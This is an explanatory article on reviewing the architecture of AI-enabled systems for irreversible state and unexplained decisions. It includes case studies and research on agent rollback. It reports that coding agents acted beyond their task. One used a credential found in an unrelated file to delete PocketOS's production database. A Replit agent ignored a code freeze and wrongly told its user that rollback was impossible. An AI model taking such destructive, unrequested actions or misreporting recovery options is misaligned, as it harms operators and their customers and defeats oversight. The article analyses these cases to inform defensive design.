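# Architecture review for AI-enabled systems: finding unrecoverable state and unexplainable decisions before deployment

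## What an architecture review looks for when a system contains AI

An architecture review is a structured examination of a software system's components, connections and permissions, which engineers use to find risks before they build or release the system. The practice is older than today's AI, and most of it carries over to AI-enabled systems, which combine ordinary software with a learned model that makes or shapes some of the decisions. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two faults are worth looking for while the design is still easy to change. One is unrecoverable state, a condition from which the operator cannot return the system to an acceptable one in the time available. The other is the unexplainable decision, for which the operator cannot later establish what produced it and on whose authority.

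In the talk *Overcoming Software Architecture Challenges for ML-Enabled Systems*, Ozkaya (2021) uses Bass, Clements and Kazman's textbook definition of architecture as the "set of structures needed to reason about the system", which means its components, the relations among them and the properties of both. Ozkaya adds that an architecture allows or prevents the qualities its owners want. For example, if a design keeps no old copy of a customer file, the operator cannot restore that file.

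An invented example will help. A wholesaler of building supplies gives its clerks a purchasing assistant:

```
clerk (user) --> model --> tools --> data store (stock, past orders)
                                 --> outside services (suppliers, email, bank)

model and tools --> log
```

When the clerk types a request, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, which makes the assistant an agent. The system's state is everything it holds that affects what it does next, including the stock records, the settings, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and any memory of earlier conversations. External effects are changes outside the system's own storage, such as an order at a supplier, a sent email or a payment. The model is one of several components, and for each connection in the system a reviewer can ask who may send a command through it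 and what happens if the command is wrong.

### Who reviews, when, and what comes out

*Architecture reviews* (Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues, 2005) gives two purposes for a review: to find problems before they become costly to fix, and to inform senior managers in time for them to make decisions. There is less agreement on how formal a review should be. *The Review Process* (2020), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends that the team that built the system review it repeatedly, in blame-free conversations that take hours rather than days and end in a set of actions. AWS's current procedure, described in *Well-Architected Framework Review (WAFR)*, has a preparation phase, a phase in which the team answers set questions, and a phase in which it turns the findings into changes.

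Researchers have tended to want reviewers from outside the project. *Software Architecture Review* (2009) surveyed practitioners and found that they rarely used outside reviewers and relied on informal, experience-based methods. The survey is old, but the concern about reviewing without outsiders is easy to understand, because a team that has assumed for a year that somebody else keeps the backups will have trouble noticing the assumption.

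AI adds to the people an architecture review should consult. *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?* (Ozkaya, 2021) describes interviews with practitioners about mismatches. These are problems caused by incorrect assumptions about parts of the system, made by the data scientists who train a model, the engineers who build it into a product and the staff who run the product. The researchers sorted the information these groups had failed to share into seven categories and 34 attributes. Reviewers who hear from only one group will probably adopt its assumptions.

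Some review methods are more structured. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) tests a design against concrete scenarios, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands in a system's control structure. A checklist takes less effort. AWS's *Appendix A*, a checklist for agent systems, has 41 questions and 150 recommended practices, and AWS rates omitting 90 of those practices as high risk. Several practices concern checkpoints, rollback and stored records of decisions. None of the 150 titles mentions reversing an effect outside the system, which is the hardest part of recovery, so a team could go through the titles without considering it.

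### State the operator cannot undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions that change the world by what can follow them:

- A *reversible* action has an exact inverse. Deleting a newly created file cancels its creation.
- A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but a further step leaves things acceptable. The traveller who cancels a ticket pays a fee. That further step is a compensating action.
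- An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost, as when a payment has settled or somebody has deleted the only copy of some data.

State belongs to the same class as the action that produced it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses the same division for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, the lowest being "no effect". Just below irreversible is "hard to recover", which covers cases where recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort.

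The schemes classify sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because the readers may already know what it contained. Each classification seems right for some emails. A correction fixes a wrong delivery date but doesn't help with a leaked price list, so a reviewer has to look beyond the name of the tool and classify the consequence.

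Whether an action can be reversed depends as much on the surrounding system as on the action itself. A deletion is irreversible without a backup and may be reversible with one. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Suppose the assistant overwrites a figure in the wholesaler's stock records. Somebody must have the old figure in full. Whoever is to repair the damage must already have permission to write it back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen or acted on the wrong figure in the meantime, so the third requirement fails once a supplier has read it and shipped plasterboard. An audit log can satisfy the first requirement without satisfying the other two.

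Rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, can also cause damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and a later writer changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the agent's starting copy then erased the later work in all four versions of the file. A merge that compared the saved copy with the current one removed the agent's edit and kept the rest, but where both edits fell on the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve. The test used small artificial files with no simultaneous writing, but the hazard is common enough that a review should check for it.

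The labels themselves are also unreliable, so somebody should test a design document's claim that an action is "reversible". When one of the two authors reviewed 148 class ratings in their registry of agent tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher.

It also helps to ask where the state is held. Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's internal context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes in the world, which may remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes rollback of internal state, of a half-finished workflow and of external effects, and finds that rollback of external effects is especially rare. According to the survey, the system has to store what it needs to undo an action at the time the agent acts. For the wholesaler, that means keeping the supplier's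 order number and the cancellation deadline. The undo window is the time before that deadline, when someone can still cancel the order without loss.

Two figures let a reviewer check "in the time available". The recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much recent data the operator may lose, and the recovery time objective (RTO) limits how long restoration may take. The glossary entry *RPO*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the RPO as the point in time to which the operator must recover data after an outage.

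Suppose the wholesaler takes orders evenly round the clock, sets an RPO of four hours, and can tolerate at most eight hours without a working order system. It backs up its database once a day, at 02:00. At 17:00 the assistant deletes the database, and the wholesaler loses the fifteen hours of orders taken since the last backup, far more than the RPO allows. Restoring the backup takes six hours and re-entering the lost orders takes staff another three, so recovery takes nine hours, one more than the wholesaler can tolerate. Under NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), reprocessing time counts towards the maximum tolerable downtime, so the RTO must normally be shorter than that maximum. Here, with three hours of re-entry, the RTO could have been five hours at most. Backing up every four hours would fix both problems, because staff would have at most four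 hours of orders to re-enter. That would take about 48 minutes at the same pace, and the whole recovery would take under seven hours.

Restoring from a backup works only if the backup survives. A failure domain is the set of things that a single fault or command can destroy together. NIST's guide advises planners choosing an off-site store to consider whether the same disaster could reach both sites. With an AI agent, the disaster may be a single delete command with permissions covering both the database and its backups. Recovery rules can also differ within a single incident, as they did after the deletion at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. The guide calls for including recovery methods in the architecture during development, when moving a backup only requires changing the plan.

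### Decisions nobody can account for

A decision record is what a system stores about one decision: the inputs, the versions of the model and its settings, the output, the permissions in force, and the person or component responsible. If the purchasing assistant orders 4,000 bags of cement when the warehouse needed 400, different problems can stop the manager who investigates from finding out why.

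There may be no record of what the model relied on. The log may have an entry for the order, but no system saved the stock figure that the model read beforehand. Or the record may exist, but the people who need it can't get it because it is on the model supplier's servers and the contract gives the wholesaler no right to it. Or the manager may have the whole record, including every message and tool call, and still be unable to tell from it what caused the extra zero. It might have come from an out-of-date figure, a confusion between bags and pallets, or a line in a supplier's email that the model treated as an instruction.

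These problems need different remedies. A missing record needs new fields in the log, and an unobtainable one needs a contract or an access rule. If the record is complete but the cause is still unclear, more logging may not help at all, because the record is only a trace. A trace shows what happened, including the inputs, the tool calls and their order, whereas an explanation accounts for why it happened. That usually means knowing what would have changed the result, such as whether the assistant would still have ordered 4,000 bags if the stock figure had been correct.

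One way to check whether a decision can be explained is to replay it from its record and see whether the same result follows, then perhaps replay it with one input changed. The model's own statement of its reasons belongs in the trace, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it is another output and may not match the actual cause of the decision.

Traces are still worth having. To improve explainability, Ozkaya recommends instruments that let engineers trace a system's recommendations. Ozkaya also recommends co-versioning, which links the training data to the parameters, the model, the evaluation data and results, and the model in service. Without those links, the manager may not be able to tell which model ordered the cement.

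### What the learned component changes

Language models commonly choose each next fragment of text by a weighted random draw, so a request that produced a correct order before can later produce a wrong one. One successful test run is therefore weak evidence that the system works, and a decision record has to include the output itself because the model may not generate it again.

An agent also takes actions that nobody listed in advance. In a conventional purchasing program, an engineer can find every place where the code places an order. An AI purchasing assistant chooses its own sequence of calls, so the reviewer has to start from what the tools allow rather than what the designers expect. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT is normally a harmless read, but the keyword does not prove that the command changes nothing. Their classifier treats any call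 it does not recognise as irreversible. This kind of caution can mean frequent interruptions. One version of their approval rules, applied to 1,209 recorded runs with no attack in them, would have required human approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times a run.

The assistant can start to behave differently without any change to the wholesaler's code if a supplier updates the model or a colleague rewords the standing instructions (the prompt). For that reason, AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns teams against treating prompt edits as low-risk. It advises them to keep versions of prompts, tool permissions and decision limits, mark one configuration as known to be good, aim to restore it in under five minutes, and rehearse the restoration every quarter. The advice is sensible, though AWS offers no measurements to support the five-minute target. Restoring an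 earlier configuration affects only the assistant's future behaviour and does not cancel cement orders already placed.

Permissions, backups and logs are still ordinary design choices, and they determine much of what happens after a mistake. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or a more capable model cannot unsend an email, and that the unavoidable burden of undoing actions shrinks only if somebody changes the tools. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions, so it reveals little about agents, but they are right to focus on the tools. The wholesaler could create an undo window by making its ordering tool hold each order for thirty minutes before sending it. It could also cap what the assistant may spend without a clerk's approval. A reviewer can check the cap in the payment settings, the backup times in a configuration file and the log's fields in its specification,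 all before the model handles any orders.

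## PocketOS, April 2026: one deletion, two sets of recovery rules

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held those firms' live data, on 24 April 2026. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day, and Railway later responded on its blog. Crane and Railway agree on how the deletion happened but differ on the recovery and on who was at fault.

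### How the agent deleted the database

The order of events is fairly clear from Crane's post and Railway's account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the post at length, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side.

1. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
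2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key did not fit. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to clear the obstacle by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk, at Railway.
3. It found a Railway API token in a file on the user's machine. An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a service, and a token is the password that a program sends with them.
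4. It sent one command, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of a volume.
5. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups disappeared too. Crane put the time at nine seconds.

The token could do far more than PocketOS needed. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created it to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of the company's services) and had no idea it could also delete a volume. A token's scope is the set of places and operations for which it is valid. Abdelwahab confirms that this token had account scope, the widest Railway offers, which covers everything the customer has in every workspace.

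It is less clear why a staging task deleted a production volume. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* makes this explanation plausible, because it distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment, and the deletion command takes the volume's ID. Still, the agent's account is weak evidence, and Abdelwahab writes only that the volume was a production volume.

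The press treated the same reply as a confession. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that the agent ignored instructions against destructive commands. But the instruction the agent quoted prohibits only destructive commands in git, the program developers use to keep versions of their code, and a call to a cloud provider's API is not a git command. A better instruction might have helped, but it would have been one more piece of text for the model to take into account, and the token would still have allowed the deletion.

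### A 48-hour window with a way around it

Railway's customers could delete a volume through the dashboard, the website where people manage their servers by hand, or through the API. Railway used soft deletion for dashboard requests, marking the volume for removal but keeping it for 48 hours and emailing the customer a link to restore it. If the request came through the API, Railway deleted the volume immediately and the customer could not undo it.

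A reviewer who tested a deletion in the dashboard would therefore have classed it as reversible for two days, which was wrong for the API, the route an agent was likely to take. The delay protected people who already had to click through a confirmation page, but it did not apply when a program sent the command with nobody watching. Abdelwahab explains that release scripts had long relied on the API to run any command as soon as it had checked the token. That is a fair reason for leaving most commands alone, but a weak one for deleting a database without delay.

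The loss was worse because the backups shared a failure domain with the live data. Customers could schedule daily, weekly or monthly backups of a volume, but Railway's *Backups* lists this known limitation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab describes the API deletion as cascading, meaning that deleting one thing also deletes whatever depends on it.

Copies of this kind protect against some failures that matter, though Crane argues that they protect against none. If a faulty release fills a table with wrong prices, the volume is still there and its owner can restore yesterday's copy. But the copies are useless against a command that deletes the volume, and PocketOS had no other copy less than three months old.

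### What customers could have known

Railway had published most of this. Its API documentation warned that the command would permanently delete the volume and all its data, and its customers had already run into the consequences.

On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer found two volumes attached at the same place in one service, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them through the API, but picked the wrong one, and asked whether Railway had any snapshot from before 20:40 that evening (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The post mentions no AI agent and describes a person making the same mistake as in the PocketOS case, with the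 same command.

The backup problem was also familiar. Well before the incident, tlonny wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about often wiping test volumes and worrying about one day wiping production and losing the backups too. The advice was to keep a copy elsewhere.

Before the incident, Railway's *Public API Reference* stated that a personal token could access all of a customer's resources, while a project token worked in only one environment. Neither description mentions a limit on the type of command. In mariocodesforfun's thread *API Token Read Only Access*, also from before the incident, one customer asked whether Railway had read-only tokens, and another wanted them for peace of mind when using AI agents.

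All of this was public, but it was scattered across separate pages and forum threads. Somebody creating a token to manage web addresses had no obvious reason to read about deleting disks. An architecture reviewer would, because the job includes tracing each credential to the worst command it permits. The reviewer would still have had to search the machine to learn that PocketOS had left such a token in a file the agent could read, since that wasn't in the documentation.

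### Three months of data lost, then recovered

Crane first described a severe loss. The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Jacobs (2026) reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

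Restoring the old backup rolled back PocketOS's database but not the records held by Stripe, the payment service. Rental firms that had joined in the previous three months no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the two sets of records.

Railway later recovered the data, according to a 27 April post by Crane reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again. The deletion therefore caused a few days of disruption and a great deal of manual work, but not the permanent loss of three months of records. PocketOS presumably still had to add anything it had entered in the old copy over that weekend to the recovered one.

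Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, but he doesn't say whether Railway used them here. He also writes that the cascade made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which might mean they still existed on Railway's disks. Without knowing which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS's data, another customer can't tell whether the same recovery would work again.

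There are reasons to doubt it. The employee who answered antjanlaban offered no disaster backup, and the thread records no recovery. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone else was handling the ticket, and that the matter was resolved after Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on X. A reviewer can't derive a recovery time objective from that. Railway had a copy of the data, but PocketOS had no commitment about when, or whether, it would get the data back.

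### What Railway changed and what it left open

In Railway's *Changelog #0288*, the company announced that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. The changes closed the route that the agent had taken, though not every similar one:

| Action | Before the incident | After the fixes |
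|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | 48 hours to undo |
| Delete a volume through the API | No undo | 48 hours to undo |
| Backups, after an API deletion | Vanish with the volume | Delayed deletion |
| Wipe a volume, keeping it in place | Backups go too | Backups go too |
| Create a read-only token | Not possible | Not possible as of August 2026 |

Wiping is the clearest gap. In May, after the fix, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a database volume. They were told that a deleted volume could still be recovered within 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway has announced that it is separating backups from volumes, but it has kept the warning about wiping in its documentation since the fixes.

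Tokens have changed less. Abdelwahab promises a review of how customers choose a token's scope, and recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse any tool it has. In August, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and that dimau could use the newer connection and instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS had relied on instructions too.

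A 48-hour window also works only if somebody notices the deletion. Crane noticed within minutes. If nobody had looked until Monday morning, a window that opened on Friday afternoon would already have closed. Railway emails a restoration link, but the API's response doesn't mention the delay. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes trying five times in August to remove an unwanted volume, because each attempt reported success but the volume stayed on the list. The volume was in its 48-hour window the whole time. The dashboard did not show it because it belonged to no service, so a customer who wanted it back would have needed to find the email. According to a Railway reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody can shorten the window, which makes sense if it is meant to protect customers from hasty commands.

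Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples was typing the volume's name, which an agent could easily do. Another was approval by text message, which would be much harder for an agent unless it could also read the phone. Requiring approval stops the deletion before it happens, but it interrupts legitimate work every time. A delay barely affects ordinary work, and the two could be combined for production data.

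### Replit, DataTalks.Club and a television season

In other incidents, too, recovery depended on which copies survived. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform company, had deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which had entries for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. He tried anyway and recovered the data by hand.

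That wrong answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because an operator who believed it might have given up on recovery or overwritten the remaining data while starting again. The agent may have had no information about the platform's recovery functions. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation addresses the fault most directly, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying a freeze.

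In March 2026 Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, published an account of how the online course provider had lost its production database. He had been using the coding agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud servers according to a written configuration. According to Chandler, the agent had created duplicates by mistake and deleted the real database while trying to remove them. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had upgraded to a plan with faster support. Like PocketOS, he depended on a copy that his supplier could reach. His remedies, none of which changed the agent, were more backups in more places, daily restore tests and deletion protection, a setting that blocks delete commands until somebody switches it off.

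The third case may not involve an AI agent. In October 2026 the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, disappeared weeks before its premiere. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, cites the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources blamed an agent with access to the production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI. TV4 has kept the details private, so outsiders can't determine which account is correct.

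TV4 does confirm that the backup failed and the raw footage survived. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027. The editors can remake the season from the footage, but not by the original date, so the edit was unrecoverable in the time they had. If the backup had worked, it would have mattered much less who deleted the edit.

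### Was it the customer's fault or the platform's?

Computing reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS. The company had let an AI agent work on a machine that held a powerful token, and had kept its only recent backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. The documentation described both risks. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer said others should be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file.

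Crane put most of the blame on Railway. He wrongly claimed that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful; narrower ones existed. But a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. If his domains belonged to the production environment, the token had to work there, and Railway's documentation described no way to allow changes to domains while forbidding deletions. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious and that the easiest path gave tokens too much access.

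The earlier loss on 13 April also counts against Railway. Abdelwahab argues that agents are riskier than people partly because a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help. The customer on 13 April did so, but the deletion was already final. The spokesperson's description of the PocketOS incident as a "rogue customer AI" omits this, as does Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's philosophy had always been to make every action undoable. That claim is also hard to reconcile with a command that Railway's own documentation described as permanent. Railway added the delay within days of the PocketOS incident, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

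On balance, Railway was better placed to prevent the deletion from being final, because only Railway could change the API for everyone. But PocketOS was in a better position to limit its own losses. If it had sent a daily export of its database to a second provider, it would have lost at most about a day of bookings, even after an instant, permanent deletion. Railway now describes such exports as the layer of backup that the customer controls entirely.

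That adds work. In document8n's *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a customer who had read about PocketOS objected to setting up and monitoring one provider to back up another, and considered keeping the copies in the same Railway project instead. Railway replied that this would be convenient but would not count as a real backup if something took down the whole project. The customer's objection may be right for a hobby site, but a company whose customers can't hand over a car without its database should pay for the second provider.

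### Questions that would have exposed the faults

A reviewer could have put these questions to PocketOS before 24 April, and most of them need only an afternoon and a disposable test volume:

1. *Which credentials can the agent read, including in files that have nothing to do with its task?* A search of the machine would have turned up the Railway token.
2. *What is the most destructive command that each credential permits, and in which environments?* For a token meant for web addresses, the answer was the deletion of any volume in the account.
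3. *Does a deletion have the same undo window in the dashboard, on the command line and through the API?* The reviewer should delete a test volume by each route and try to get it back.
4. *If this ID appears in both staging and production, what does a command that uses it change?* A test with two disposable environments would settle what the agent guessed.
5. *What else disappears when somebody deletes or wipes the volume?* The test volume needs a backup of its own, so that the reviewer can see whether the backup survives.
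6. *Where is the newest copy that none of these credentials can reach, how old is it, and when did somebody last restore it?* PocketOS's answer would have been three months old at best. The Swedish producers would have learned whether their backup worked.
7. *Who receives the warning that a deletion is pending, and will that person see it on a Saturday?* This applies to Railway's customers even after the fixes.
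8. *If recovery depends on the supplier, what has the supplier promised, and how quickly?* PocketOS and DataTalks.Club found out during the emergency.
9. *Who checks whether a rollback is possible, and how, without relying on the agent's answer?* Lemkin had to find out by trying it himself.

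## STRATUS and other experiments in undoing what an agent did

PocketOS recovered its data from a copy that Railway held, and Jason Lemkin recovered his by trying a manual rollback. Several research groups have tried instead to build recovery into the system that runs the agent. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which repairs faults in cloud services without a person approving each step. This work is called site reliability engineering, and it involves detecting that an online service is failing, finding the faulty part and restoring the service. Only the repair step changes the service, so that is where an agent can turn a small outage into a large one.

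### How STRATUS limits a failed repair

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The mitigation agent plans a repair and issues the commands, and the undo agent reverses them if the repair fails. Ordinary code decides which agent runs next.

The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

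1. STRATUS locks the service so that no other agent can change it.
2. It records a checkpoint of the current state.
3. The mitigation agent runs its commands, up to a limit of 20.
4. STRATUS measures how severe the service's problems now are.
5. If the service is running and the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

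The severity measure is a weighted sum:

```
severity = w1 × active alerts
         + w2 × broken service commitments
         + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

All three weights are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity. In one example, a service starts with a severity of 15. The agent stops it, installs a faulty version and restarts it, which raises the severity to 24 and then 30. Because 30 is more than 15, the undo agent restores the checkpoint. In another, the agent moves work off a failing machine. The severity rises from 12 to 18 but then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. The rule applies only at the end of a transaction because many good repairs, such as a restart, briefly make things worse.

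Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression. Their proof is that a transaction STRATUS keeps ends no worse than it began, and one it reverses ends exactly where it began, so the severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value. The argument is sound, but it assumes that undo restores the checkpoint exactly. The researchers concede that this is hard when an application holds its own state or deals with outside parties.

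The guarantee covers only what the other agents see between transactions. Customers use the service during transactions too, so they would have experienced the severity of 30. The guarantee also depends on the monitoring. If a repair corrupted an old archive without setting off an alert, the severity would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The lock restricts only STRATUS's own agents, so an undo could erase a setting that a human engineer had changed in the meantime.

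STRATUS records each change the mitigation agent makes on a stack, including the action, the resource and the resource's earlier state. The undo agent reverses these changes from newest to oldest, without making any judgments of its own. If the mitigation agent deleted a pod (a small running unit of the service) and then changed a component's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second settings change, then the first, and finally restores the pod. The cloud platform, Kubernetes, makes this easier because it continually adjusts the running service to match a written configuration, so restoring the old configuration is often enough.

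STRATUS also refuses commands that cannot be undone, such as deleting a whole group of resources, and it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them. Rules like these might not have saved PocketOS's database, because restrictions on the agent's approved tools would not have covered the token it found.

### What happened when the researchers removed undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems in two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into emulated cloud services. These are the success rates with OpenAI's model GPT-4o:

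| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

STRATUS solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, while two other agents solved five and three. It solved only two when limited to one attempt and three when it could retry but not undo, so retrying helped little when each attempt started with the damage left by the last. Its lead on this benchmark depended on returning to the checkpoint between attempts.

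Removing undo made no difference on ITBench, where there was very little need for it. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods cleared the fault, because the program that injected the fault did not recognise the new pods. The researchers note that restarting pods may not fix a real fault that persists, such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

Thirteen problems is a small test, and making the model's choices more random lowered the AIOpsLab success rate to between 33.3% and 56.4%. Undoing and retrying also takes time. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent, and nearly ten extra minutes matter during an outage. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may get more repairs right the first time.

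### Sagas, for effects that nobody can take back

STRATUS can write back an old configuration because it controls the configuration. An order from a customer also involves a bank, a carrier and the customer, and none of them will return to an earlier state on command. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long database transactions, and engineers now use it for this kind of work as well. A saga divides a job into steps T1 to Tn, each complete in itself, and pairs each step with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If step Tj fails, the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order:

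```
T1, T2, ..., T(j-1), Tj fails, C(j-1), ..., C2, C1
```

STRATUS's stack also runs in reverse, but it restores old values instead of compensating for the new ones.

Suppose a builder orders 40 sheets of plasterboard from the wholesaler for £480. An agent reserves the sheets in the stock records, charges the builder's card, ships them with an outside carrier and emails a confirmation. The order could fail before the email, if the carrier refuses the job, or after it, if a clerk discovers that the builder had already cancelled by phone.

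| Step | Compensating action | Carrier refuses the job | Clerk finds the cancellation after the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Reserve | Release the sheets | Rolls back | Has to wait until the sheets return |
| T2 Charge | Refund £480 | Compensated | Compensated |
| T3 Ship | Recall or collect the sheets | Never happened | Compensated, at the cost of a second journey |
| T4 Email | Send a correction | Never happened | Stays done, with a correction added |

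The refund compensates for the charge but does not erase it, because the card statement will show both entries and the payment company may keep its fee. The email cannot be undone because the builder may already have sent workers to the site.

How the system should undo the reservation depends on whether the sheets have shipped. If the carrier refuses the job, the sheets are still in the warehouse and the system can restore the old stock figure. After shipping, they are on a lorry, and a saga that ran C1 as soon as somebody requested the collection would add 40 sheets to the stock records before they arrived. Some might also come back broken. A reviewer therefore has to check each compensating action against every point at which the order could fail. Designers can also choose the sequence of steps. If the email goes last, a failure in the first three steps never needs a correction.

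Engineers have usually written compensating actions by hand, but in *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) have a language model write them. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. The system creates one agent to make each booking and another to cancel it, and a validation agent checks each result before the system accepts it. If a check fails, the system cancels the affected bookings in reverse order.

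The plan for cancelling a flight shows how compensation can go wrong. It cancels the reservation, seeks a refund and restores the budget. If the airline keeps $300 of a $900 fare and the system puts $900 back in the budget, the agents will plan with $300 that the traveller doesn't have. The compensating action has to record the amount the airline returned. Chang and Geng formally require a rollback to return the system to its former state, which cancelling a flight can't guarantee.

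The test cases came from a set of planning problems. In one, a family has to replan Thanksgiving dinner after a flight is delayed by three hours. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a plan that left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, although the instructions covered both. These errors are a good argument for checking a model's plans separately, but the test provides little evidence about compensation because it included no airline or bank that could refuse a refund.

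### How restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

A saga relies on a record of which steps have finished, and a restore can erase that record even when it works as designed. Suppose the wholesaler's system saves a checkpoint after reserving the plasterboard. The agent charges the card and the bank takes £480, but the server crashes before the bank's reply arrives. The operator restores the checkpoint. The restored agent has a reserved order with no payment against it, so it charges the card again, and the builder has paid £960.

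Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that current checkpoint frameworks allow this and often keep no record of the effects an agent has already released. Software engineers have three established remedies, which work best together.

An effect log is a record of external effects, kept where restoring the agent cannot overwrite it. Before the payment tool charges the card, it logs the order and the amount, and when the bank replies, it adds the bank's reference to the entry. After a restore, the tool checks the log before it charges anything. If it finds an entry without a bank reference, it has to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

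An idempotency key is a unique label on a request. If a bank that supports such keys receives the same one twice, it makes the payment once and answers the second request with the first result. Conventional software can resend an identical request, but a language model writes the request again each time. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may then not match. Ordinary code, not the model, should therefore build the key from facts that don't change, such as the order number and the purpose of the payment. Some services delete keys after a time, so a reviewer should compare that period with the age of the oldest checkpoint an operator might restore.

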